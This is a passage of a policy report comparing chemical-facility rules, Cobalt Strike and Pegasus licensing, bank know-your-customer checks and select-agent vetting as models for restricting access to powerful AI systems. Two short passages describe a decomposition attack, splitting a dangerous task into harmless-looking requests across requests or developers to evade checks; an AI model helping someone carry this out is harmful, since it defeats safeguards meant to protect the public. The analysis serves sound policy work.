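The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), an American program that began in 2007 and has since lapsed, were meant to keep terrorists from stealing or blowing up dangerous chemicals. The program monitored more than 300 chemicals, according to HSToday. Facilities that held enough of any one of them had to report it, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then judged the risk. Of about 45,000 facilities with hazardous chemicals in 2023, CISA designated only about 3,200 as high-risk,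 according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors. This was a sensible way to use a list, because a broad, simple test identified candidates and a closer review spared most facilities the expensive duties.

The high-risk facilities had to write security plans that met 18 standards, admit inspectors and have workers with access to sensitive areas checked against the government's terrorist watchlist. The checks covered about 500,000 people and found 13 matches, or roughly one in 38,000. CISA spent about $500,000 a year on the checks for about eight years, or some $300,000 per match, not counting what employers spent. A match doesn't prove there was a plot, and the checks may have deterred people from applying for jobs, so these figures don't show whether the vetting was worth its cost.

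Congress had authorized CFATS only for limited periods. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it in July 2023, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios (2023). His objection came just before a recess and was enough to let the authority expire on July 28. CISA then lost its power to require reports, inspections or security plans.

Congress has not revived CFATS, which GAO describes as discontinued, and active CISA staff supporting chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Companies can keep fences and guards, but they cannot check workers against the terrorist watchlist, because only the government can search it. GAO recommended a voluntary vetting program, but the Department of Homeland Security rejected this in August 2026, pointing out that it no longer has the legal framework for such checks.

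No one knows how much the lapse has harmed security. CISA has not assessed its effects, and GAO could not use the program's old records because CISA no longer keeps them in a reliable or readily accessible form. A regime that might end should at least preserve enough data for someone to judge later what it achieved.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs have a different weakness. They rest mainly on company policy and contracts, so each company could decide to end its own program, though a recess of Congress could not end either one. Government officials could also stop reviewing applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, which would leave the company without any checks that only they can make.

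### What an AI developer would list

The simplest thing for a developer to list is a **model**. Everyone can tell whether a request went to GPT-6.2 Astra, so the rule is as easy to check as one that names a chemical. It is often too broad, because a general model has thousands of harmless uses. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to Glasswing partners, it also excluded people who only wanted help with bookkeeping. The rule can also be too narrow, because a model with a new name or a copy made by distillation might have the same dangerous abilities, much as a designer precursor can replace a listed chemical.

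Listing a capability, such as writing working exploits, avoids that problem because the rule covers any model that has it. The developer must then decide how broadly to describe the capability. Listing "biology" would restrict nursing students, but a rule against "making this one virus more contagious" would miss the same work on a related virus. A family of related tasks is probably the best unit, as families of related chemicals have been for precursors, but someone has to test each new model to see whether the rule covers it.

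Wybitul's scheme lists a **kind of request**, which can be much more precise because one model can apply different checks to different questions. The model will refuse students if the category is too wide, but if it is too narrow, attackers can get around it by splitting a task into smaller requests (a decomposition attack), much as a chemical firm might split its production among several sites to stay under a threshold.

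A **test score** can work like a tonnage threshold, with stricter rules for models that score above it. The easiest measure is the amount of computation used in training. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* warns that computation is a coarse guide and becomes less reliable as training methods improve, because later models can do more with the same amount. Ordinary benchmarks are also unreliable, since the questions may have been in a model's training data, and a test can't distinguish between new models once they all get nearly full marks. The paper therefore gives most weight to direct tests of dangerous abilities. Even with these tests, a cutoff set too low restricts models that add little to what a search engine offers, while one set too high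 lets a dangerous model through.

MAIAM combines several of these measures. It rates a system's capability, autonomy, field of work, and intended use and demonstrated safety, then assigns the highest tier that any rating indicates. A developer's stated purpose can raise the tier but never lower it, so calling a powerful system an educational tool would not loosen its controls. The rule is hard to game, but it tends to be too broad, because one mistaken rating is enough to restrict a harmless system. The paper proposes that an independent body define the tiers, arguing that self-classification by developers lacks outside verification and that statutory thresholds are slow and coarse.

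Developers also have something like a general purpose criterion in bans such as Anthropic's on extortion, which applies in every tier. As with chlorine, such a ban covers harms that nobody thought to list, but the developer must usually infer a customer's purpose from their requests.

Quantity limits are the least helpful part of the chemical precedent for AI models. A few grams of a Schedule 1 chemical are tolerable because an army needs tonnes, whereas a single correct answer about a pathogen might be all that an attacker lacks. Quantity is a better guide to risk in computer security, where scanning ten thousand strangers' servers is more worrying than scanning one. A developer could therefore set a usage threshold for vulnerability scanning, but it would have to check users before giving them any of the most dangerous biological answers.

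## Choosing how to supply it: licensed copies and hosted software

A developer can enforce a usage limit on vulnerability scanning only if it can count each customer's scans, which depends on who runs the program. Software companies can sell a licensed copy that runs on the customer's computers, or they can sell access to a copy on their own servers, called software as a service. An open-weight model resembles a licensed copy, though usually without a fee or vetting, and a hosted model is a kind of software as a service.

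### What the vendor can see and do

A vendor that sells copies relies mainly on a contract and a license key, a code the program checks before it will run. Some programs also contact the vendor's server now and then to confirm that the license is still valid. Because the check is part of the customer's copy, a skilled person can remove it, which is called cracking, and pass the altered copy to others. The vendor can sue, but it first has to find out who did it.

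| | Licensed copy | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what customers do | Very little, unless the program reports back | Every login and request, if the vendor keeps logs |
| Limiting quantity | The key can cap the number of users or machines | The vendor can meter each account |
| Restricting by country | At the sale and the download | At every login, though users can disguise their location |
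| Updating | Customers can keep the old version | The vendor changes the program for everyone |
| Ending access | The vendor refuses to renew, or sues | The vendor closes the account |

The hosted column describes what a vendor could do, and a vendor may do less. Logs, for example, are of little use if nobody reads them. A developer may also have less control on a partner's servers than on its own, as on Amazon's Bedrock, where human review is missing.

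### How criminals got Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike, released in 2012, is a program that penetration testers use in simulated attacks to control the computers they break into. Fortra, the security company that bought it in 2020, vets its customers. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* describes the vetting as stringent, though Microsoft is Fortra's partner, so its judgment is hardly independent. Much of the abuse came from people who bypassed the vetting by stealing older versions and cracking them.

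Google researchers found that the cracked copies criminals used were typically at least one release behind Fortra's current version, according to Security Affairs. Fortra's control over updates therefore had some value. The lag also helped defenders, because a rule that detects only old releases mostly won't flag paying testers.

An old copy of Cobalt Strike was still good enough for serious crime. Microsoft says attackers used one in 2021 against Ireland's public health service and took over more than 80 percent of its IT system. State-backed groups from Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran have also used cracked copies, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

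Fortra could not switch these copies off, but it could target the servers that attackers used with them. An attacker using Cobalt Strike needs a server to send commands to infected computers, which has an internet address and usually a hosting company. In March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group that shares information about cyber threats to health care, to act against this infrastructure. Their case included copyright claims over the altered software. The partners notify internet providers and computer emergency teams, who help take the servers offline. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they also seized more than 200 domain names, generally ones under American jurisdiction because they were working through American courts.

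Police joined in on a larger scale in June 2024 with Operation Morpheus, led by Britain's National Crime Agency. Over one week, they and their partners acted against 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of them, or 86 percent, were offline, according to the agency. This is a good measure of how providers responded once someone had found a server, but it doesn't cover the servers that nobody had found. Attackers also still had their copies of the program, and the figure doesn't show how many of them rented another server.

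### What the 80 percent measures

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorized copies had fallen by 80 percent in two years. Fortra did the counting itself and had an interest in the result. According to ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow*, it counted the unauthorized copies observed in the wild each day. "Copies" presumably means running servers that Fortra could detect, since nobody can count the files on criminals' disks.

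A daily count of running servers depends on both how many servers attackers set up and how long each one lasts. If attackers set up ten servers a day and each runs for five weeks, 350 will be running on any given day. If takedowns then shorten each server's life to one week, 70 will be running, a fall of 80 percent, even though attackers still set up ten a day.

These numbers are invented, but Fortra did report that the average time from detecting a server to removing it fell to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Faster takedowns help, since an attacker may lose control of a victim's computers before finishing the attack. But a lower daily count doesn't show that 80 percent fewer criminals have the program.

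Spamhaus, an organization that tracks malicious servers, counts how many it identifies in each half-year. Its count for Cobalt Strike fell by 41 percent in the first half of 2024 (*Botnet Threat Update Jan*, 2024) and rose by 12 percent in the second half (*Botnet Threat Update Jul*, 2024), a net fall of about a third. That year lies entirely within the two years covered by Fortra's count. The two counts use different methods, and Fortra's began earlier, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, Spamhaus's figures would have looked much less impressive than Fortra's to a reader in March 2025.

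The steepest fall came later. The following figures are from Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul* (2025) and *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026). They include Sliver, a free, open-source program that anyone can download for similar tests.

| Malicious servers identified | Cobalt Strike | Sliver |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 |
| July to December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 |
| January to June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 |

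Spamhaus leaves open whether enforcement, a change of tactics by attackers or both caused the drop in Cobalt Strike servers in 2026. Its total for all malicious servers also fell by 30 percent in that half-year, so part of the drop may not be specific to Cobalt Strike. Attackers switching to other tools probably explains another part. Sliver gained 1,104 servers while Cobalt Strike lost 2,341, so even if every additional Sliver server replaced a Cobalt Strike one, the switch to Sliver would account for slightly less than half of the loss.

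Fortra had expected something like this, and Bob Erdman, its associate vice president of research and development, told ITPro that attackers might turn to other tools and to regions where Fortra and the police would have more trouble reaching them. Bridewell's *2025 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had already recorded more Sliver servers and fewer Cobalt Strike servers in 2024.

The campaign against cracked copies was probably worthwhile, but it was a slow and expensive way to enforce a license. If Fortra had offered Cobalt Strike only as a hosted service from the start, criminals would have had no old copies to crack, though they could still have downloaded Sliver.

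### When the approved customer is the problem

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, spyware that can secretly read a phone's messages and turn on its microphone and camera. Mint's *WhatsApp accuses Israeli spyware NSO Group's Pegasus of targeting users again* reports that NSO has long said it sells only to vetted government clients, for use against serious crime and terrorism. But independent investigators have documented governments using Pegasus against journalists, dissidents and human rights workers. The accused governments are customers who passed the vetting, whereas the main problem with Cobalt Strike was people who had avoided it.

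New cases continue to appear. In October 2026 Citizen Lab, a research group that examines phones for spyware, reported with "high confidence" that Pegasus had infected the phone of Vladan Djokic, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protests. KSAT's *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026) adds that the Serbian authorities have denied responsibility for earlier attacks. In December, Polish prosecutors announced charges against nine people over the use of Pegasus in Poland, where the current government accuses its predecessor of spying on the opposition.

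Identity checks are little help here, because a police force that spies on a rector would pass them. To catch such misuse, the vendor would have to monitor what its customers do, and people dispute how much NSO can see. The company insists that only its clients operate Pegasus and that its staff cannot see what the clients collect. Amnesty International, which has studied NSO's internal documents, believes that NSO runs the servers that deliver the spyware and relay its data, and that it monitors customers' systems. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, went further and alleged that NSO "had full access" to what the Polish services collected (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). NSO did not respond to requests for comment.

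If Amnesty is right, Pegasus is closer to a hosted service than to a licensed copy, and NSO has had more opportunity to notice abuse than it admits. NSO would then find it harder to disclaim responsibility. A vendor in this position has a reason not to look too closely at how its product is used, and its customers have a reason to prefer that it doesn't, because they are buying secrecy. Hosting lets a gatekeeper monitor users, but someone else may have to require it to.

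Dependence on the vendor at least makes it harder to keep using the product after a license ends. Thailand's national police told a court that their narcotics bureau had bought Pegasus but stopped using it in October 2020 because it had no budget to renew the license, according to The Thaiger's *เพกาซัส คืออะไร* (2026). But investigators later confirmed that Pegasus infected at least 30 people in Thailand between that month and November 2021. They did not identify the operator, but if the police account is true, someone else was using Pegasus there.

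### The WhatsApp judgment

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued NSO over a 2019 campaign against about 1,400 of its users. A federal court in California found NSO itself liable in late 2024, and a jury awarded about $167 million in punitive damages in May 2025. In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4 million and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. The final judgment was $4,447,190. NSO appealed the liability ruling, the damages and the injunction, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), and the case was still before the appeals court in May 2026. Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal.

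In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that it had broken the injunction with an operation that sent malicious links to fewer than ten users, most of them in Jordan and Lebanon. Hamilton refused on October 16 because WhatsApp had not supplied "clear and convincing evidence", according to *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026). WhatsApp had relied on one of Meta's investigators, who described 23 new accounts that he linked to NSO. WhatsApp withheld details of how he found them because it feared they would help spyware companies avoid detection. Apple dropped its case against NSO in 2024 over a similar worry.

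WhatsApp is a hosted service with records of what happened on its servers, but it still couldn't prove its claim without revealing more than it was willing to. An AI developer that sued a customer for misuse might face the same choice. The developer could instead close the account on much weaker evidence, which makes enforcement faster but gives an honest customer less chance to contest a mistake.

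### What hosting solves and what it costs

Hosting largely solves the problem of copies that remain in use after the license ends. If Anthropic ends an organization's access to Claude Mythos, the organization has no old version to keep running, unless someone has stolen the model's weights.

Bad customers remain a problem for hosted services. Cloud computing companies rent out computers, and attackers rent control servers from them. In the first half of 2026 Spamhaus found 1,017 new malicious servers at DigitalOcean, 335 at Amazon and 172 at Microsoft, which helped lead the campaign against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Spamhaus attributes high counts to poor customer checks by the networks or their resellers. The counts show that fraudulent customers get through even at companies with plenty of money and expertise, but they aren't adjusted for size, so a higher count doesn't mean a company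 is more careless than a smaller competitor. A host can remove fraudulent customers once it notices them, though some will open new accounts.

Stolen credentials are a problem under both arrangements. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Cobalt Strike linked servers taken down in major police operation* reports that criminals have used stolen Cobalt Strike licenses as well as cracked copies. A stolen password can open a hosted account just as easily, but the host has a better chance of noticing a login from an unexpected country and can cancel the password immediately.

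This control makes honest users depend on the vendor. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Infrastructure Downtime* (2024) warned that customers would be unable to download or update Cobalt Strike while its download servers were offline for up to half an hour of planned maintenance in March 2024. Their installed copies would presumably have kept working, but a similar interruption to a hosted service stops everyone's work. Losing an account is worse, as OpenAI members found when they lost Daybreak Blue in August. Hosting also lets the vendor see confidential work, so a law firm might reasonably worry about an AI developer's logs for much the same reason that Tusk worries about NSO's access.

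Shalev Hulio, a co-founder of NSO, now urges governments to buy their own AI models and run them on their own infrastructure, so that no outside supplier can cut them off, according to HotNews.ro's *De la spart telefoane, la păzit secrete de stat*. He has a business interest in this advice, but the risk he describes is real. However, a developer that supplies a model this way may be unable to see misuse or withdraw access. If the government later used the model against its critics, the developer could rely on little except its original vetting and a contract.

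## Checking who the customer is: bank know-your-customer rules

A developer that can't monitor its customers has to choose them well at the start. The Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, requires banks to screen new customers and monitor them afterwards. Most other countries have similar laws, because more than 180 have committed to the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that combats money laundering and terrorist financing.

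### The procedure

When a furniture importer applies for an account at an American bank, the bank collects its name, address and tax number, then verifies them, for example against the company's registration papers. For a person, the bank would also take a date of birth and might check a passport or a credit agency's records.

Next the bank looks for the company's beneficial owners, the people who really own or control it. Under the American rules, it must identify everyone who owns at least 25 percent, directly or through other companies, and one person who runs the business. If a woman owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns half of the importer, her share is 30 percent and the bank needs her name. If five partners own 20 percent each, none reaches 25 percent, and the bank needs only the manager's name. The bank must check that the people named are real, but it can normally take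 the company's word that they are the owners.

The bank then rates the risk. FATF calls for a "risk-based approach", meaning closer checks on customers who seem more likely to launder money and lighter checks on the rest. An importer that pays a few Italian suppliers by bank transfer would probably get a low rating. If the importer took in a lot of cash and paid companies in a country known for corruption, the bank might ask where the money came from and review the account more often.

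The bank uses this profile to judge what activity is normal for that customer. If the importer said it would deposit about $40,000 a month and then deposits $400,000 in cash, the bank's software should alert an analyst. The cash may have an innocent explanation, such as a warehouse sale.

If the analyst finds no such explanation, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the US Treasury. This duty generally applies to transactions of $5,000 or more, and the bank usually has 30 days to file. The bank needs only suspicion, not proof, and it must not tell the customer about the report. It also reports cash transactions above $10,000 to FinCEN separately, whether or not they look suspicious.

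A report doesn't oblige the bank to close the account, and the police sometimes prefer to keep it open so they can trace the money. But a bank that keeps filing reports on the same customer will find it hard to explain to its regulator why it still serves them, so it often ends up closing the account.

### Who owns the company

The search for owners is the easiest step to defeat. A shell company has no real business but can hold bank accounts and property in its own name, and someone can set one up online within days. Most serve lawful purposes, but they become dangerous when nobody can trace them to a person.

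The United States briefly tried to build a government record of company owners. From January 1, 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required many companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN (Weber and Issar, 2026, *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*). In March 2025, FinCEN exempted American companies through an interim rule. On August 11, 2026, it made the exemption permanent and said it would delete the information Americans had already submitted (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small Business*). The requirement now covers only certain companies formed abroad and registered in the United States, and they report only their foreign owners.

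Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the old requirement as a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners and said that ending it would not compromise national security. Banks must still ask companies who owns them, but they can no longer expect to have a government record to compare with an American company's answer.

How much that record would have helped depends on whether anyone checked the entries. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) found that Britain's public registry, which then required no proof of identity, listed a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven". Britain began requiring company owners to verify their identities in November 2025.

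### Asking for an anonymous company

In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how well such identity rules work in practice. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms, in 182 countries, that set up companies for clients. They asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm would need. FATF standards require that authorities be able to find a company's real owner, which in practice means that the firm has to collect proof of identity.

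The researchers assigned the emails at random so that differences in the replies would reflect differences between the customers. The low-risk customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. The corruption-risk customer came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. The terrorism-risk customer was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities. Other versions of the email mentioned the FATF rule, threatened penalties or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

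Of the firms that replied, 48 percent neither refused the business nor asked for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo ID. This includes 22 percent that asked for no identification at all. The next table gives the results for the international sample, which included only a few American firms, as percentages of all emails sent.

| Customer | No reply | Refused | No ID required | Weaker ID required | Certified ID required |
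|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 44.9 | 11.1 | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 |
| Corruption risk | 53.6 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1 | 10.1 | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 |
| Offers extra payment | 49.9 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 |

The signs of corruption made practically no difference to the chance of getting an untraceable company. A customer with or without them would have needed to send 11 or 12 emails on average. The terrorism-risk customer would have needed to send about 18, which could still be done in an afternoon.

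Findley and colleagues also report that firms were less likely to demand certified documents from the corruption-risk customer than from the low-risk one. This comparison covers all emails sent, including those that went unanswered, and the corruption-risk customer received fewer replies. Among firms that replied, about a third demanded certified documents from each customer. Comparing only these firms weakens the randomization, but it suggests that they treated the two customers much alike.

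Some firms probably stayed silent out of caution, since riskier customers got fewer replies. But caution does not explain most of the silence, because more than 90 percent of the firms that had never answered also ignored a harmless follow-up from the researchers.

Telling firms about the FATF rule had little effect. In a separate American sample, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, cut offers to set up a company without identification from 11.1 to 7.6 percent of emails. Firms seem to have responded more to a nearby enforcer with a reputation than to knowledge of the rule. Offering to pay extra made firms less likely to demand certified documents, but it did not make untraceable companies easier to get.

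Firms in rich countries were the least likely to ask for identification. A customer would have had to approach about 8 of them to find one that wanted none, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. Findley and colleagues conclude that rich governments lack the will to enforce the rules, since poorer governments manage to enforce them. The United States did not license or regulate these firms at all, so many American firms that asked for no identification were ignoring an international standard without necessarily breaking American law.

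The researchers never bought a company, so some firms may have asked for identification later. The emails in the first experiment also date from around 2010 and 2011. But when the team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, 10 percent of emails brought an offer that didn't require identification, compared with 8.7 percent the first time. The two pools of firms differed, so this is weak evidence that compliance declined, but it shows no clear improvement after a decade of new rules.

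*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports an experiment in which the researchers used shell companies they had formed to ask the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked innocuous. The banks barely distinguished between them, if at all, in how often they offered an account or properly identified the owners. The amount of money the customer offered made equally little difference. The researchers suggest that banks may simply be following routines.

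Senior FATF officials have made similar complaints. Marcus Pleyer, then its president, said in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers took a "tick-box approach", checking that people filled in the forms without attending to the real risks. A developer that asks every applicant for the same documents could easily fall into the same habit. It could test its reviewers much as these researchers tested the banks, by sending in applications that differ only in one worrying detail and seeing whether the responses differ.

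### TD Bank

Identifying customers does little good if the bank doesn't monitor their accounts. In October 2024 TD Bank, then the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to violate the Bank Secrecy Act. Its penalties totaled about $3.1 billion, including about $1.9 billion that it agreed to pay to the Justice Department, Fortune (2024) reported.

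TD Bank's monitoring system left out most check transactions, many electronic transfers between American accounts and several other payment types. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank did not monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). It added no new monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022, even as it introduced new services such as Zelle, which sends money between people almost instantly. Senior executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", which meant that budgets were not to grow from year to year.

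Nearly all of the $18.3 trillion was presumably lawful. Prosecutors identified three laundering networks that together moved more than $670 million through the bank. The largest deposited cash in accounts held in other people's names and gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. Employees who accepted the deposits failed to record who had brought in the cash, so the bank failed at identification as well as monitoring.

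Better software would have fixed only part of this, because staff could see piles of cash on the counter. One manager emailed another about a laundering scheme: "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." The bank told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers. It also let more than $5 billion move through accounts it had already decided to close.

An outsider would have had trouble detecting any of this from the bank's written policies, which looked adequate. Two figures from the case would have been more informative: the share of activity the bank monitored, and how much a customer could still do after the bank decided to remove them. An AI developer could publish the equivalent figures.

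### Cost and benefit

It is hard to tell how much crime these rules prevent. Ronald Pol, a researcher on money laundering policy, argued in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that they prevent almost none. He estimated that authorities recover about $3 billion of the roughly $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1 percent, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times the amount recovered.

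All three figures are uncertain. Nobody can observe criminal income directly, and the $3 trillion estimate rests on a 2011 United Nations review that put such income between 2.3 and 5.5 percent of world output. Countries are inconsistent in how they report seizures. Estimates of compliance costs come largely from industry surveys, some run by companies that sell compliance products, and include work that banks would do anyway to prevent fraud. But even if criminals made only half as much as Pol assumes, authorities would be recovering 0.2 percent of that income.

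A better reply to Pol is that seizures don't measure deterrence. If a drug dealer keeps his cash in a garage because he fears a bank's questions, the rules have inconvenienced him even though nobody has seized anything. Pol's ratio also leaves out the convictions for the original crime that bank records help to secure. *Global Shell Games* makes the related point that totals of seized money give little idea of how many violations go unnoticed.

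Seizures can't show how much laundering the rules deter, but that is no evidence that they deter much. The price of laundering would be a more useful measure. If the controls work, launderers should be able to charge criminals more, just as methamphetamine became more expensive after the 1995 shutdown. The shell company experiment comes close to such a measure, with effort in place of money, and the effort required was small, at a dozen emails.

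Pol's comparison is a good reason to doubt that the rules are worth their cost, but it doesn't show that they achieve nothing. Similarly, an AI developer couldn't tell how much its access controls achieve by counting only the attackers it had banned.

### Lawful customers who lose their accounts

Banks sometimes close or refuse accounts because a type of customer looks risky, even without evidence against the particular customer. Regulators call this de-risking, and customers usually call it debanking. Banks have a reason to do this, because a small money-transfer business might earn them a few thousand dollars a year, while one bad customer could bring an investigation.

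In 2018 Congress's auditors at GAO surveyed banks along the Mexican border, where regulators watch cash closely, and estimated that 80 percent had closed accounts for reasons connected with money laundering risk. That figure is a share of banks, not customers, and many of the closures may have been justified. But a similar share of banks said they limited or did not offer accounts to some high-risk customers because those customers attracted extra scrutiny.

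The shell company experiment illustrates why lawful customers suffer. The terrorism-risk customer was fictitious, but an honest Lebanese consultant who worked for aid organizations in Saudi Arabia might have sent the same email. Firms replied to 42 percent of those emails, compared with 55 percent of the low-risk customer's. If firms had been as sensitive to risk as FATF wanted, they would have turned away more honest people like him. Firms also refused about one in nine low-risk customers outright, a higher share than for corruption-risk customers.

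A customer who loses an account often can't find out why. Because the bank must keep a suspicious activity report secret, it may give no reason even when the suspicion rests on a mistake the customer could easily clear up. OpenAI members who lost Daybreak Blue in August had a similar problem, although company policy rather than law kept support staff from explaining.

In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to act against banks that close accounts because of customers' politics, religion or lawful business. Since April 2026 British banks have generally had to give customers with new contracts 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing their accounts, with exceptions for suspected crime. The British approach seems easier to apply to AI. A developer could suspend a dangerous capability at once but give the user some weeks to save ordinary work and contest the decision.

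### Know-your-customer rules for computing power

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed applying bank-style customer checks to cloud companies, before an AI model is trained. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power, or compute, that most developers rent it from these companies. Under their proposal, the US government would require the companies to identify their largest customers, keep records, report customers who match high-risk profiles and refuse service when the government requires it.

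The scheme would apply only above a threshold of total computation. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into an approximate number of operations, so they would not need to inspect a customer's code or data. Most customers would never come near the threshold. The government would have to keep adjusting it as training methods improved.

Egan and Heim also point out that a cloud company, unlike a chip exporter, can cut off a customer at any time. A customer could evade the threshold by splitting a training run among several companies, as money launderers split deposits to stay under $10,000. Cloud companies would therefore have to share information, and Egan and Heim recommend that the government explain how they can do this without breaking competition law.

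On January 29, 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs similar to those banks have had for years, as Mayer Brown (2024) explained. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024), the companies would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners training large models that could be used for malicious hacking.

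The idea came from an executive order of January 2021 that was mainly about foreign hackers who rent American servers. *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists the records described in the order, including a customer's name, national identification number, means of payment and the internet addresses used to reach the account.

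The rule has apparently not been finalized. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. American cloud companies can still identify customers voluntarily, and some do for their own protection.

A different customer check did take effect on November 19, 2026, as part of the Commerce Department's rule on remote access to advanced chips. A company that sells these chips to a foreign data center is now expected to find out how the data center screens its own customers, including whether anyone in China or another restricted country owns or controls them. If the data center won't or can't provide enough information, the seller must presume the sale is prohibited unless it can resolve the doubt, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

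This makes the seller responsible for its customer's customers, much as a bank has to look behind a company to its owners. It also creates consequences for staying silent, which the firms in *Global Shell Games* would rarely have faced. But the rule is narrower than the 2024 proposal. It covers companies with ties to particular countries, not criminals in general, and it doesn't apply to data centers inside the United States. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the Commerce Department has the legal authority for all of it, because Congress never passed the bill that would have explicitly granted this power.

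### What replaces the transaction record

When bank monitoring works, it is because every payment leaves a small, standard record of the amount, the date and the accounts at both ends. A bank can search millions of these records automatically. If the money goes to another bank, that bank has a record too, so investigators can follow the money.

For a cloud company, the nearest equivalent is the customer's bill. The company can count chip-hours as easily as dollars, but they only show it how much a customer computed, not why. That may be enough to notice someone training a frontier model. It would not be enough to notice a criminal using a finished model to break into hospital computers, because this takes far less computing power. Egan and Heim's proposal does not cover such use.

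A developer that hosts a model has customers' actual requests and the model's answers, which in some ways is a much better record than a bank's. A bank can learn very little from a $900 payment to a laboratory supplier, but a developer can see immediately what a request to make a virus resistant to a vaccine is about. The developer's record also intrudes more on customers' privacy, because it might include a full description of an illness when a bank would see only a payment to a clinic.

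An AI provider's record is worse than a bank's in other respects. In money laundering, moving the money is often itself the crime, so the evidence is in the bank's own files. An AI user commits the crime somewhere else, perhaps months later, and no second party has records that could confirm what happened. Requests are also harder to sort than payment amounts, because a defender and an attacker might send the same one.

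A developer can partly make up for this by recording what each customer is supposed to do, as a bank does when it asks the furniture importer about expected deposits. Suppose a security firm has permission to test a Dutch hospital's network. If its requests start to concern a bank in Brazil, a reviewer can ask about the new client without deciding whether any one request was malicious. For this to work, the developer has to record the stated purpose in a form that software can compare with requests, such as a list of approved systems, and the customer has to keep it up to date.

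The developer also needs to keep the requests. If a customer is exempt from data retention, filters can still block a dangerous request, but an investigator can't search the previous six months for a pattern. If the customer resells access in its own product, the developer may have a complete record of requests without knowing who sent them. The ban on passing restricted cyber access through to clients avoids this problem, but it also excludes useful products.

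Finally, banks all send their reports to FinCEN, which can notice that one person made odd deposits at five banks, even though each bank saw only a fifth of the money. AI developers exchange some information about threats, but they have no counterpart to FinCEN. A user who splits an attack into three harmless-looking parts and takes each to a different developer could therefore pass every developer's checks, even if all three had verified the same passport.

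## Vetting people and laboratories: the select agent program

A passport check doesn't show whether a person should be trusted with anthrax, so the American rules on select agents, the listed pathogens and toxins, also cover people's records, the laboratory and its planned work. At the end of 2024, only 230 institutions had permission to hold a select agent.

### How a laboratory gets permission

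A university that wants to study the bacterium that causes plague first appoints a responsible official, an employee who deals with the government and has the authority to make the university follow the rules. The university then submits an application that lists the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Government staff review the application and inspect the site. If the university meets the requirements, they issue a certificate for that work. The university must normally renew the certificate at least every three years.

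Each person on the list, including the responsible official, also needs a security risk assessment. Despite the name, this is an electronic records check, in which an FBI unit looks for disqualifications set by law, such as a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use or unlawful presence in the United States. Approval lasts three years.

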